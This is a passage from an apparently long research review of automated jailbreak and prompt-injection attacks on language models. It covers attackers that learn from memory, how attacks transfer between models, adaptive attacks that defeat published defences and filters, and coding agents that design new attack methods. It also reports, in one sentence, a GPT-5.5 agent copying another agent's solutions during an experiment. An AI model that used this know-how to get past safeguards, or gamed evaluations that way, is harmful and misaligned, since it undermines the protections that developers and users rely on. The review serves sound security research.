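1,145 / (40.72 − 16.59) ≈ 47.5 requests,

that is, on the 48th request. This assumes that the saving is the same from the start. In the 400-request run the attacker was slower at first, and with those figures the break-even point moves to about the 55th request. By the 400th, it had used 6,809 attempts including practice. At 40.72 attempts each, a memoryless attacker would have needed roughly 16,300.

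Counting requests understates the benefit, because the attacker with memory also fails less often. It needed about 18 attempts per success, including attempts on requests that failed, while the memoryless attacker needed about 57. By that measure, the attempts saved make up for those used in practice after 30 successes.

The calculation also counts the practice attempts but not the jailbreaks they produced, which suits a laboratory better than a real attacker. Practice produced 50 successful jailbreaks at about 23 attempts each, so an attacker who wanted those 50 answers anyway would be ahead of the memoryless version before practice ended. This is possible because the practice stage can show the attacker model a few rewrites that worked on earlier requests, which is a crude memory of the kind GAP uses.

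Practising is not worthwhile for an attacker with only one request, because it would take 1,145 attempts to save about 24. Such an attacker gains only if someone else has practised and passed on the skills, which raises the chance of success from 72% to 93% with no extra attempts.

### Near-copies, a shared judge and unchanging targets

AdvBench is a poor place to test whether lessons carry over to new requests, because many of its requests are near-duplicates. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* created it by having a language model imitate a small set of requests written by people. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023) found that 24 of the 520 requests were slight variations on one question about bombs. When Mazeika and colleagues merged requests with the same meaning, only 58 remained.

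MemoAttack's practice and test pools share no entries, but they must share many of these underlying requests. If the 520 entries were spread evenly over the 58 requests, each entry would have about eight near-copies. The 50 successful practice requests would include a near-copy of more than half the test requests. By the 200th test request, nearly every new one would resemble one the attacker had already worked on. Part of the learning curve may therefore come from the attacker running out of new problems. Testing on a set without near-copies would give a better estimate of how much memory helps an attacker whose requests vary.

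The same model guides MemoAttack's search and judges whether it has succeeded, a practice that Mazeika and colleagues warn can lead an attack to overfit the test metric. Memory could make this worse, since a skill that exploits a quirk of the judge builds up a good record and gets used more. To check the judge, three outside researchers rated 100 answers without seeing its scores. The judge's score was within one point of their average for 92 of the answers, and where they differed, the judge was usually stricter. This makes a large error unlikely, but the sample contained ten answers at each score from 1 to 10, so the judge had counted only ten of them as successes.

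The targets also stayed the same throughout. One family of skills, descended from a single skill learned in practice, received 57% of the credit for final successes in the log. A developer who trained the model to refuse attacks that use those skills might remove much of the attacker's advantage, at least until the attacker found a replacement. MemoAttack can retire skills that stop working, but because the targets were fixed, the experiments could not show how quickly it would recover.

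The experiments included no closed frontier model and did not test whether skills learned on one target work against another. *Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) partly fills both gaps for a related kind of attack, prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page. The study's attacker, PIMiner, keeps a library of strategies from earlier targets and a summary of recent experience with the current one. Wang and colleagues removed both, leaving an attacker that remembered only its attempts at the current case. They tested it on 21 cases against four models not used to build the library, including the closed models Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1.

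With ten attempts per case, removing both kinds of memory lowered the average ASR by about 20 points when Claude Haiku 4.5 was the attacker and about 18 when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was. Both drops are close to MemoAttack's 21 points, but the tasks and budgets differ too much for the match to mean much. Removing either kind of memory alone also lowered the ASR. Claude Opus 4.5 was much harder to attack. Even with its full memory, PIMiner succeeded in only one of 21 cases on one benchmark and one of 30 on another. Wang and colleagues left that model out of the ablation because its success rates were too low to compare designs.

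## Whether learned attacks work on other requests and other models

MemoAttack practised on the same model it attacked, and all its requests came from a single benchmark. Its experience would be more useful to an attacker if it also helped with other kinds of request, against another developer's model, or against the next version of the same model. How well experience carries over depends partly on what the attacker has stored.

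Some attackers store an exact input, such as a template with a gap for the request, which transfers only if the same wording works in the new setting. Others store a strategy, which an attacker model turns into a new input each time and can adapt as it does so. AutoDAN-Turbo's strategy library kept working when Liu and colleagues moved it to new targets. An attacker may also store only a preference, which is a record of which known jailbreaks have worked best. A preference can go out of date even if they all still work, because a different one may now work better.

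### Learning which published jailbreak to use

*Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* studies an attacker who stores only a preference among jailbreaks. This attacker has no expertise but has collected 70 published jailbreaks, and does not know which of them suits the target. The attacker tries one jailbreak on each of the study's 9,036 practice requests and uses the outcomes to decide which to try next. Trying all 70 on every request would take more than 630,000 queries.

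MemoAttack's controller faces the same bandit problem when it chooses among skills. It can explore by trying a jailbreak to find out how well it works, or exploit by using the one with the best record. In the study's main experiment, the attacker explores on the practice requests, freezes what it has learned, and then makes one attempt at each of 1,239 new requests. In another version, it keeps learning during the test.

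The researchers compared several algorithms, including Thompson sampling with one Beta distribution per jailbreak. Another, EXP3, gives each of the *n* jailbreaks a weight *w* and picks jailbreak *i* with probability

pᵢ = (1 − λ) × wᵢ / (sum of all weights) + λ / n.

The last term guarantees every jailbreak some chance of selection, so exploration never stops. After a success, EXP3 multiplies wᵢ by exp(λ / (n pᵢ)), a larger increase for jailbreaks it rarely picks. Unlike Thompson sampling, EXP3 does not assume that each jailbreak has a fixed success rate.

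The targets were 15 open-weight models from Meta, OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Without any jailbreak, they gave harmful answers to 44% of the test requests on average, so the test is fairly easy. The best single jailbreaks raised the average to as much as 73%. Thompson sampling did better still, beating a random choice of jailbreak by about 37 percentage points. EXP3 beat a random choice by about 27 points.

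These gains came with only one attempt per request. An attacker that only has to choose a jailbreak can use its experience on its first attempt, whereas AutoDAN-Turbo cannot use its library until its second.

Neither Thompson sampling nor EXP3 uses the content of a request. Each learns one ranking of jailbreaks for each target, so its lead over the best single jailbreak must come mainly from choosing jailbreaks that suit the target. This is clearest on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, where a jailbreak that was among the best on other models succeeded on only 6% of requests. Thompson sampling found others that raised the ASR to 49%. Algorithms that also used the request's text did worse than Thompson sampling, and the researchers are not sure why.

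On Llama 3.1 8B, the ASR generally rose with the number of practice requests for every algorithm. Spread evenly, 9,036 practice requests allow about 129 tries of each jailbreak. An attacker with no practice stage has to learn during the test itself, which allows only about 18. The algorithms that try one jailbreak at a time did much worse in that setting. The 97% average in the paper's abstract comes from a version that tries five jailbreaks on each request, so it reflects repeated attempts as well as learning.

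With the same number of queries, a simpler attacker could try all 70 jailbreaks on each of 129 requests and keep the one that succeeds most often. The researchers chose an order of requests to mislead this method, and it then picks a jailbreak that succeeds on only 5.1% of test requests to Llama 3.1 70B, while Thompson sampling reaches 67.2%. In a random order, 129 tries per jailbreak should usually be enough to tell a good one from a very poor one. The study is therefore better evidence that experience with a target helps than that an attacker needs a bandit algorithm to gain that experience.

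The requests cover finance, healthcare, education, cybersecurity, law and public harm. To test transfer between domains, the researchers had each algorithm practise on five domains and attack the sixth, repeating this for every domain. Each algorithm's average ASR stayed within about 6 percentage points of what it achieved after practising on all six. With Thompson sampling, ASR ranged from 81.8% in healthcare to 87.6% in finance. An attacker can therefore succeed on a subject it has not practised on, at least when the target's safeguards are similar across subjects. The experiment did not include a target with extra protection in one domain, such as a filter for questions about biological weapons.

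### Taking a ranking to another model

An attacker may prefer to practise on a model that it runs itself. To test whether this works, the same study used an EXP3 ranking learned on one model to attack another. When the target was Google's Gemma 3 27B, practice on the smaller Gemma 3 12B gave an ASR of 87%, 2 points below practice on the target itself. Practice on the still smaller Gemma 3 4B gave 82%. Practice on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which is from a different model family, gave 88%.

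Learned attacks are harder to transfer to the gpt-oss models, because different jailbreaks work best on them than on other models. Closed models may be harder too. In a small test, jailbreaks chosen using a ranking learned on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on 21% of requests to xAI's Grok, and the result varied with the model's settings and the time of day. Measuring how much the ranking helped would require the success rate of randomly chosen jailbreaks on Grok.

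Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, tested how much of a ranking depends on chance. They started with 75 one-billion-parameter models, made by running pretraining, the first and longest round of training, three times on each of 25 datasets. The three runs on a dataset differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. The researchers then gave every model the same safety training twice, with different seeds, and had each of the resulting 150 models answer each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times.

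The table compares pairs of these models. The correlation measures how closely two models match in which prompts get past their refusals. The next column gives the chance that a prompt with a success rate of at least 90% on one model also reaches 90% on the other. The last column shows how often a jailbreak template that leads another by 10 to 20 points on the first model trails it on the second.

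| What the two models share | Correlation | Reliable prompts that stay reliable | Leads that reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run and dataset | 0.984 | 75.0% | 2.2% |
| Dataset only | 0.811 | 60.9% | 25.3% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | 26.6% |

Pretraining again on the same data changed the results almost as much as switching to different data. Of 91 templates, the one that worked best on one model also worked best on the other in 67% of pairs that shared a pretraining run, but in 27% of pairs that shared only a dataset. Some of these differences are noise, since each template had between 5 and 24 prompts and even models that shared a pretraining run had different best templates in 33% of pairs.

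A jailbreak that works best on one model may not be the best on another, but it may still be nearly as good. Chang and colleagues took the tenth of prompts that worked best on one model and tried them on a model from another pretraining run on the same data. The success rate was only about 7% lower in relative terms. This helps to explain how a ranking from Llama could work so well on Gemma. Both studies had many good jailbreaks to choose from. In *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, 16 of the 70 jailbreaks succeeded on at least 60% of requests on average.

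Based on these results, an update that only repeats the safety training should leave most of an attacker's ranking intact, but the attacker may need to practice again on a newly pretrained model. However, the models were far smaller than commercial ones, and all of those in the table had the same safety training. Chang and colleagues also counted any answer other than a refusal as a success, even if it was harmless.

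### Predicting which attacks will transfer

Similarity between models can also be measured directly. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) compares 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The study applied 33 kinds of jailbreak to 313 harmful requests and sampled ten answers from every model for each of the 10,329 resulting inputs. An attack's strength on the source model is its mean StrongREJECT score, from 0 to 1, over the ten answers. The attack counts as a success on the target model if its highest score on that model is at least 0.5.

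To measure the similarity of two models, Angell and colleagues used 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded each model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt, about 80% of the way through its layers. For every prompt, they found the 100 others with the closest activations. This gives each model a set of neighbouring pairs, and the similarity of models A and B is

(number of pairs in both sets) / (number of pairs in either set).

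Two models with the same neighbours everywhere score 1. Because the prompts are harmless, the measure doesn't depend on how either model refuses.

For each pair of models, Angell and colleagues then calculated how well an attack's strength on one model (the source) predicts its success on the other (the target). They used the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen attack that succeeds on the target is stronger on the source than a randomly chosen attack that fails on the target. A value of 0.5 means that strength on the source predicts success no better than chance, and 1 means that it separates successes from failures perfectly. They averaged the two values for each pair, one with each model as the source.

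AUROC tended to rise with similarity. No pair of highly similar models had a low AUROC, but some dissimilar pairs had a high one, so high similarity predicts transfer more reliably than low similarity predicts its absence. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

The AUROC has limits as a forecast. It shows whether source strength ranks attacks correctly, and it can be high even if few of them succeed on the target. Angell and colleagues also chose the layer at 80% because it predicted transfer best, which probably makes the relationship look somewhat stronger than it would on new models. The target also had ten chances to give a harmful answer. For nearly one input in five, the ten scores ranged from 0 to 1, so a test with a single answer would have missed many of these successes.

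A second experiment gives better evidence that similarity causes transfer. Angell and colleagues trained a source model to imitate the target's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions (distillation). They mixed in the source model's own refusals so that it would keep refusing harmful requests. In one pair, where Qwen 2.5 14B imitated Gemma 2 27B, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs they tried, attacks that were strong on the source then worked better on the target, both for the existing jailbreaks and for new ones tuned on the imitating model.

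During this training the target receives no harmful requests, so a company that watches for repeated jailbreak attempts would see only ordinary questions until the attacker was ready. Three pairs are a small sample, though, and distilling one model into another of the same family hardly changed how similar they were.

### Where tuned suffixes and images fail

Research on transfer between language models began with suffixes, strings that GCG tunes and appends to a request. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, success on commercial models rose during the first half of the tuning and then fell, even as the suffix kept improving on the open models used to tune it. The later steps seem to have overfitted the suffix to those open models.

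Later results on transfer between models are mostly modest. *LARGO* (2025), which presents a newer way of tuning suffixes, reports a best transfer rate of 31%, from Llama 2 13B to a smaller Llama 2 model. Suffixes tuned on Microsoft's Phi 3 worked 13% of the time on Qwen 2.5 14B. Even a small change to a model can stop suffixes from transferring. *Snare* (2026) describes a defence that retrains a model with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Suffixes tuned on either the original or the retrained model almost never worked on the other.

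Suffixes can also fail to transfer between requests to the same model. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, tuned 100 GCG suffixes for each of 100 requests on four open models and tried each suffix on the other 99 requests. The further a suffix pushed a model's activations away from the refusal direction, the more likely it was to work on a new request. Earlier research had found this direction by subtracting the average activations for harmless prompts from those for harmful ones.

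Similarity in meaning between the old and new requests explained less than 5% of the variation in every model. Attackers with memory often look up past successes on similar requests, as MemoAttack does when it selects examples, but similarity would be a poor guide for reusing tuned suffixes. The finding also fits the small effect of changing domains in the bandit study, although the two kinds of attack are very different.

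On Llama 3.2 1B, suffixes rarely transferred, whatever the request. Ball and colleagues tried suffixes tuned for 20 requests on all 20, and 552 of 40,000 combinations (1.4%) worked. When they changed the tuning to favour a larger push away from refusal, the rate rose to 2.1%. Still, Llama's suffixes transferred better to Qwen 2.5 3B, which is less resistant, than Qwen's suffixes did to Llama.

Attacks hidden in images transfer even less. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) covers more than 40 models that accept both images and text. Images tuned to jailbreak one model, or several at once, generally failed on others. Transfer partly succeeded between models that started from identical weights and were then trained somewhat differently. One explanation in the paper is that an image gives the tuning algorithm so many values to adjust that it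 can find a solution that fits only the models it was tuned on.

Attacks that work through the meaning of a text tend to transfer better. *ICON* (2026) describes an attack that builds a misleading context over several turns. Prompts that had succeeded on Claude 4.5 also succeeded, unchanged, on GPT-4o 95.9% of the time and on Llama 4 92.3% of the time. The rate from GPT-4o to Alibaba's Qwen-max was 67.9%. These rates exclude requests on which the attack failed on the source model, so they are higher than an attacker's overall success rate would be. *SoK* (2026), a survey of many attacks, also found that persuasion and rewriting transferred well, but even the best attack averaged only about 43% on other models.

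How well an attack transfers also depends on the target model. *JailBound* (2026) tuned attacks on Qwen 2.5 14B and tried them unchanged on other models. They transferred well to several open models but succeeded only 20.8% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's filters, the model's training and its size could all contribute to the lower rate, and an attacker outside the company can't separate their effects.

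Attacks learned on harder targets seem to transfer better to other models, since an attack that works only because its target is weak has little chance against a stronger one. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) trained an attacker model by reinforcement learning, storing its experience in its weights. The attacker's success on new models depended heavily on which model it had trained against, and stronger targets gave better results. Ball and colleagues' suffixes show the same asymmetry between Llama and Qwen. In *Not All Turns Matter*, training against two models at once also improved transfer considerably.

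### From one version to the next

Developers replace their models often, so an attacker's experience is more useful if it still works on a new release. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) tested this on four generations of Google's Gemma. Mitra ran an evolutionary algorithm three times against each Gemma generation to build archives of varied attacks, then replayed every archive on the other three generations.

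Between 12% and 34% of the archived attacks produced harmful answers on the generation they had evolved against, but only 1.4% to 7.9% did on other generations. Attacks from Gemma 3, the most vulnerable generation, worked 33.7% of the time on Gemma 3 and 2.4% of the time on Gemma 4. At most, about 7% of the attacks that worked on Gemma 3 also worked on Gemma 4.

The old attacks may have worked less well than plain requests. Plain requests from HarmBench got harmful answers 11.3% of the time from Gemma 3 and 4.6% from Gemma 4, while attacks from other generations got them at most 6.7% and 2.8% of the time. The comparison is inexact because the archives contain a different mix of requests. But a lower rate is plausible, because many of the attacks encode the request, and a model that fails to decode it cannot give a useful answer.

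The conclusion depends on what counts as a success. The first version of Mitra's paper counted every answer that was not a refusal, which gave transfer rates of 44% to 46% for Gemma 3 and 14% to 18% for Gemma 4, but most of those answers were harmless. The corrected figures still depend on a small judge model. Mitra rechecked 46 answers that this model had judged harmful, and a larger model also judged 34 of them harmful.

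DeepSeek's models are a contrasting case. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine of the research organisation FAR.AI reported in *Security Stress Test* (May 2026) that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every harmful request they sent it directly, so a one-shot evaluation with plain requests would have given it a perfect score. They then tried a jailbreak written for its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, and shared on social media. Unchanged, it succeeded on 100% of requests in every domain they tested, including chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. They estimate that the attack takes about 15 minutes of a person's time.

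The two results are compatible because Mitra averaged over whole archives, including attacks that had failed on the original model, while Struppek and colleagues tried one jailbreak that had already become popular. Their result shows that an old attack can still work on a new release, but not how often that happens. An attacker who keeps a large collection needs only a few attacks that still work. Mitra's archives could each hold up to 288 attacks, so at a transfer rate of 2.4%, a full archive would still contain six or seven that work on Gemma 4. However, the algorithm evolved each of those attacks for a particular request, while the DeepSeek jailbreak worked on every request that Struppek and colleagues tried.

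## Twelve published defences tested again by adaptive attackers

When an old jailbreak still works on a new release, the developer can add a defence, such as a filter or further training, and confirm that the old jailbreak now fails. An attacker who adapts to the defence may still get through. Research on image classifiers had shown this by 2018, and in October 2025 Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, showed it for language models. They attacked 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, and reached rates above 90% against most of the 12.

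### The precedent in image classification

To turn a picture into an adversarial example, the standard attack uses the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the classifier's error fastest. The attack repeats one step many times:

new image = Proj(current image + α × gradient direction),

where α is the size of the step and Proj trims the total change to a fixed limit.

A defence can stop this attack by making the gradient useless, without making the classifier any more robust. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that seven of nine defences at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018 relied on this effect. Some processed the image in a way that has no usable gradient. For these, the researchers kept the processing when computing the classifier's answer, but substituted the gradient of a smooth function that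 does almost the same thing. For defences that added randomness, the researchers averaged the gradient over many random draws. They circumvented six of the seven defences completely and one partially.

The share of researchers who tested their own defences against adaptive attacks then rose from almost none in 2017 to nearly all by 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues nevertheless circumvented all 13 of the recent defences they examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), although almost all had passed an adaptive test by their own designers. Designers often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without changing it to suit the new one, which was a poor substitute for working out how the new defence could fail. The stronger attacks needed closer study of each defence but no new techniques.

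Some defences hold up partially. Adversarial training, which trains a classifier to resist new attacks generated as it learns, survived the 2018 tests, but it lowers accuracy on ordinary images. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), no defence yet combines practical robustness, provable guarantees and the ability to scale to large models.

Adaptive testing follows a rule from cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher must stay secure even if the enemy obtains the whole system. Only the key, which is easy to replace, has to remain secret. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) applies this rule to machine learning, and argues that designers cannot reasonably expect to keep a defence's algorithm secret, even when attackers have no access to the model's internals. A defence may still use a secret random value, as long as the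 test assumes that the attacker knows how the defence generates it.

### Four kinds of attacker

Nasr and colleagues describe all their attacks as the same loop. The attacker proposes inputs, scores the results, selects the most promising inputs and uses them to update its next proposals. Nasr and colleagues built four versions, which differ in what the attacker learns from and how long it keeps that information.

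The gradient attack is GCG, which keeps only the string of characters it is tuning. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on language models unreliable and used GCG against only one defence.

The reinforcement-learning attacker is a language model without safety training. It sends an input, receives the answer and a score, and revises the input, for five rounds. It runs 32 such sessions for each test case, and training adjusts its weights to make high-scoring inputs more likely, so earlier sessions influence later ones. Nasr and colleagues also gave it the methodology section of each defence's paper at the start.

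The search attack uses an evolutionary algorithm. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes eight new inputs at a time after reading a selection of earlier ones, along with their scores and the target's answers. A database holds the best inputs, but only for the current run.

Human contestants, the fourth kind of attacker, can remember whatever they learned on earlier challenges and from years of other people's jailbreaks.

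None of these attackers was tested without its stored experience, so the results show what adaptation and compute achieve together, but not how much memory contributes. MemoAttack's ablation did measure the contribution of memory.

### Fixed and adaptive scores

Three of the 12 defences add instructions to the model's prompt, three train the model further, and four are filters that screen text for attacks. The remaining two rely on a check that the attacker is not supposed to know about. Only two of the 12, RPO and Circuit Breakers, aim to stop jailbreaks. Nasr and colleagues tested the other ten against prompt injection, the kind of attack that PIMiner uses. On HarmBench requests, the reinforcement-learning attacker reached an ASR of 98% against RPO, which adds an optimised prompt, and 100% against Circuit Breakers, which trains the model to resist harmful requests.

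Most of the prompt-injection tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles tasks such as managing email and booking travel. The table compares AgentDojo's fixed attack template with the search attack on 80 scenarios. The search attack could send up to 800 queries per scenario and counted as successful if any one of them worked.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search |
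|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON (hidden check) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

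The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so it could not show whether any defence helped. The search succeeded in 47% to 81% of the same scenarios. Fixed attacks gave similarly misleading results for models defended by further training. MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to ignore injected instructions, had a published attack success rate of 2% against AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the search reached 96%.

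Some defences reduced the search attack's success rate. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard lowered it from 100% to 71%, but the filter also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%. Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompt-based defences offer no improvement over an undefended model. The Gemini results fit that conclusion, but the result for Spotlighting on GPT-5 Mini does not. There the attack's success rate fell from 75% to 47%, a drop too large for chance to explain easily in 80 scenarios.

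Nasr and colleagues warn against using their attack success rates to rank defences. They followed each defence's original test procedure where they could, so the benchmarks differ, and they chose whichever attack they thought most likely to work. Even the AgentDojo results are not fully comparable. For instance, the search also received the filter's confidence score when it attacked a filter, and the Protect AI rates leave out some tasks that were impossible to complete with that filter in place.

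Part of the gap between the fixed attack and the search also comes from repetition, since the fixed template gets one attempt per scenario. Successful searches against Gemini 2.5 Pro took a median of 13 queries without a defence and between 14 and 46 with one. An attacker that learned nothing but had a 5% chance of success on every attempt would also need a median of 14. Giving Gemini the same number of attempts without showing it earlier results would measure how much the feedback helped.

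One comparison does isolate the effect of a form of experience, knowledge of the defence. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, MELON attributes the action to injected instructions and blocks it. Even without information about how the defence worked, the search succeeded 76% of the time against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B. With full access to MELON's paper and code, it learned to make the agent behave differently in the two runs and succeeded 95% of the time.

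### The human contest

More than 500 people took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges based on AgentDojo. They could see the agent's reasoning and actions but did not know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence.

People and the search attack both attempted 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the humans, because many people worked on each scenario and the search had only one run. Three people each attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in about 75%, roughly two more scenarios than the search, and the other two people did worse than the search.

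The contestants as a group eventually beat every challenge in the contest, although their success rate per attempt was low. Against MELON, at most 2.4% of their submissions worked on any one model.

Attacks succeeded more often per submission against some defended agents than against undefended ones. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 23.8% with the PromptGuard filter. A filter that only blocks text cannot help an attacker, so contestants' behaviour probably explains the difference. Each pair of challenges used the same task, and contestants may have carried ideas from one to the other. The contest also rewarded the shortest successful input, which encouraged contestants to keep submitting shorter versions of inputs that already worked. The contest did not measure the effect of contestants' memory, which could have been large.

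### Whether enough compute breaks every defence

Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker has a large amount of compute, because they want to know whether a defence works rather than how hard it is to break. One could object that an attacker with unlimited compute will eventually get past any defence, so the test cannot identify the useful ones.

They reply that security researchers have long assumed a powerful attacker, and that this still allows defences that rely on computational difficulty. Breaking a good cipher takes more computation than any current technology can provide. A defence that fails after a day on a cluster of ordinary graphics processors offers no comparable protection, and they argue that nobody should call it secure.

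That is a good answer to a developer who claims a defence is robust. It is less helpful to a company choosing between two imperfect filters, because the company has to know how much time and money an attacker would have to spend to get past each one. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters can stop unsophisticated attackers, and they leave the efficiency of their attacks to future research.

The objection is also weaker against the search results, because the search was limited to 800 queries per scenario and its success rate usually levelled off after 100 to 200.

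These attacks also would not have broken every kind of defence. Nasr and colleagues left out systems such as CaMeL, in which the agent fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted material. Injected text cannot change that plan, so the attack would have been certain to fail in most of the study's scenarios. But these systems suit fewer kinds of task and make the agent noticeably less useful.

### Agents that design attacks

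Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each must be tuned to its defence. In 2021, Martin Vechev of ETH Zürich and co-authors automated part of the work with a tool that builds attacks from reusable components. They tested it on 24 defences for image classifiers. On 10 models, it found between 3% and 51% more adversarial examples than the best existing tool.

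By 2026, AI agents could write new attack algorithms. In *Claudini* (2026), a coding agent receives the code and results of 33 published attack methods, including GCG and many methods derived from it. The agent writes a new method, tests it within a fixed compute budget and uses the result to design the next. Each new method joins the collection, so the agent builds on its own experience as well as other people's.

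The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 develop methods on three open models, using the artificial task of making each model produce random text. They then tested the best method on the 70-billion-parameter MetaSecAlign, which none of the agents had worked on. It forced the model to output a chosen word in all 50 test cases, while the best existing method, after extensive tuning, succeeded in 82%. The agent had stored a procedure for tuning suffixes, which transferred well to the new model, although suffixes tuned on one model seldom work on another. The procedure requires the target's gradients, so attackers can't use it directly on closed models.

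To test how much the agents depended on earlier research, the researchers gave them only GCG instead of the full collection of 33 methods. They measured progress by the loss, which falls as the model becomes more likely to produce the desired text. Opus 4.6 reached a best loss of 2.12 with GCG alone and 0.12 with the full collection. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the figures were 6.03 and 1.06. A conventional tuning tool with the full collection reached 1.70 by tuning a method designed by people, a lower loss than either agent reached with GCG alone.

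Even in this test, the agents had some access to earlier work. They could use the internet, and Opus 4.6 found another published method there. The GPT-5.5 agent discovered that a Claude agent was running on the same computers and began to copy its solutions, so the researchers stopped the run and restarted it from an earlier point. Both models may also have learned about attack methods in training. The advantage of prior knowledge over none could therefore be larger than measured.

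Most of the improvements in *Claudini* came from combining and tuning published methods, and new ideas were rare. *Claudini* argues that any new defence should at least have to survive attacks designed by agents. A realistic test would also give the agent the published methods, because real attackers have them. The results do not fully refute Tramèr and colleagues, because the winning method was a better general-purpose optimiser and their argument was about finding the weakness of a particular defence.

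In *AgenticRed*, Yuan, Nöther and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 the broader task of designing complete attack systems, which can include several language models and their own search procedures. In each of ten generations, GPT-5 writes three systems as code. The pipeline tries each on 16 HarmBench requests, tests the best one on 50, and adds it to an archive that GPT-5 reads before the next generation. The pipeline also records which inputs succeeded or failed. The best system against Llama 2 7B reached an ASR of 96%, compared with 36% for AutoDAN-Turbo.

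The archive started with two human-designed attack systems. When Yuan and colleagues removed the stronger one and ran the search again, it stopped improving after the second generation. GPT-5 reinvented a mechanism similar to the missing one, but the systems it built were less robust. This experiment removed one good example but kept the rest of the archive and the record of past inputs, so it shows the value of a strong starting point but doesn't show the effect of having no memory.

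GPT-5 also used knowledge from its training. Its designs repeatedly used techniques from the jailbreak literature, including attack templates in all ten generations. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced it as designer, it used much less earlier research and improved only slightly on the original archive.

The finished systems also worked on newer models. The best system developed against Llama 2 7B had an average success rate of 85% across seven of them, including 100% on GPT-5.1 and 48% on Claude Haiku 4.5. A system developed against Qwen3 8B, an easier target, averaged 70%. This fits the pattern that attacks developed on harder targets transfer better, but the first system also used about 324 queries per success, compared with 49 for the second, so the extra queries may explain much of its lead.

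## One attempt against repeated attempts on the models of 2026

The attack systems that GPT-5 designed for Yuan and colleagues used dozens or hundreds of queries per success, so their scores do not measure how the same models would handle a single attempt. Other researchers sent both single attempts and longer attacks to the same recent models. In the two most detailed of these studies, the attacker keeps nothing from one request to the next, so the results measure what extra tries and feedback add to a one-shot score without memory.

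### Four attacks on three Claude models

Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence published *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* in June 2026 and later revised it. Franco attacked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and added Fable 5.1 in the revision. The attacks used only the text of the models' answers. The 7,826 requests cover ten areas of harm, including fraud, cybersecurity and child safety.

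Two of the four attacks search separately for each request. One is a small version of TAP's tree search, with three rounds. If each tree starts from a single input, that allows at most 24 attempts per request (3, then 9, then 12). The other, PAIR, runs eight parallel conversations of up to 12 rounds each. The third attack, Persuasive Adversarial Prompts (PAP), rewrites the request once to make it more persuasive, for example by appealing to authority, and does not use the target's answer. The fourth, h4rm3l, applies six fixed disguises, such as encodings and role-play templates.

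During each attack, a scorer model flags possible successes. Five judge models from different companies then assess the flagged answers, and Franco counts a success only if at least four of them rate the answer harmful. Successes that the scorer misses never reach the judges, so the rates are more likely to be too low than too high.

| Attack | Unit | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
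| Tree search (TAP) | Requests | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Revision after refusals (PAIR) | Requests, partial coverage | 7.66% | 4.70% | Not run |
| One-shot persuasion (PAP) | Requests | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Static disguises (h4rm3l) | Attempts | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |

The rates for static disguises are shares of attempts, with six attempts per request, so they look too low beside the other rates. The disguises succeeded 80 times against Opus 4.8, and therefore on at most 80 requests, or 1.0%. For Fable 5, the maximum is 0.2%. Tree search still succeeded on at least eight times as many requests to Opus 4.8 and at least 23 times as many to Fable 5.

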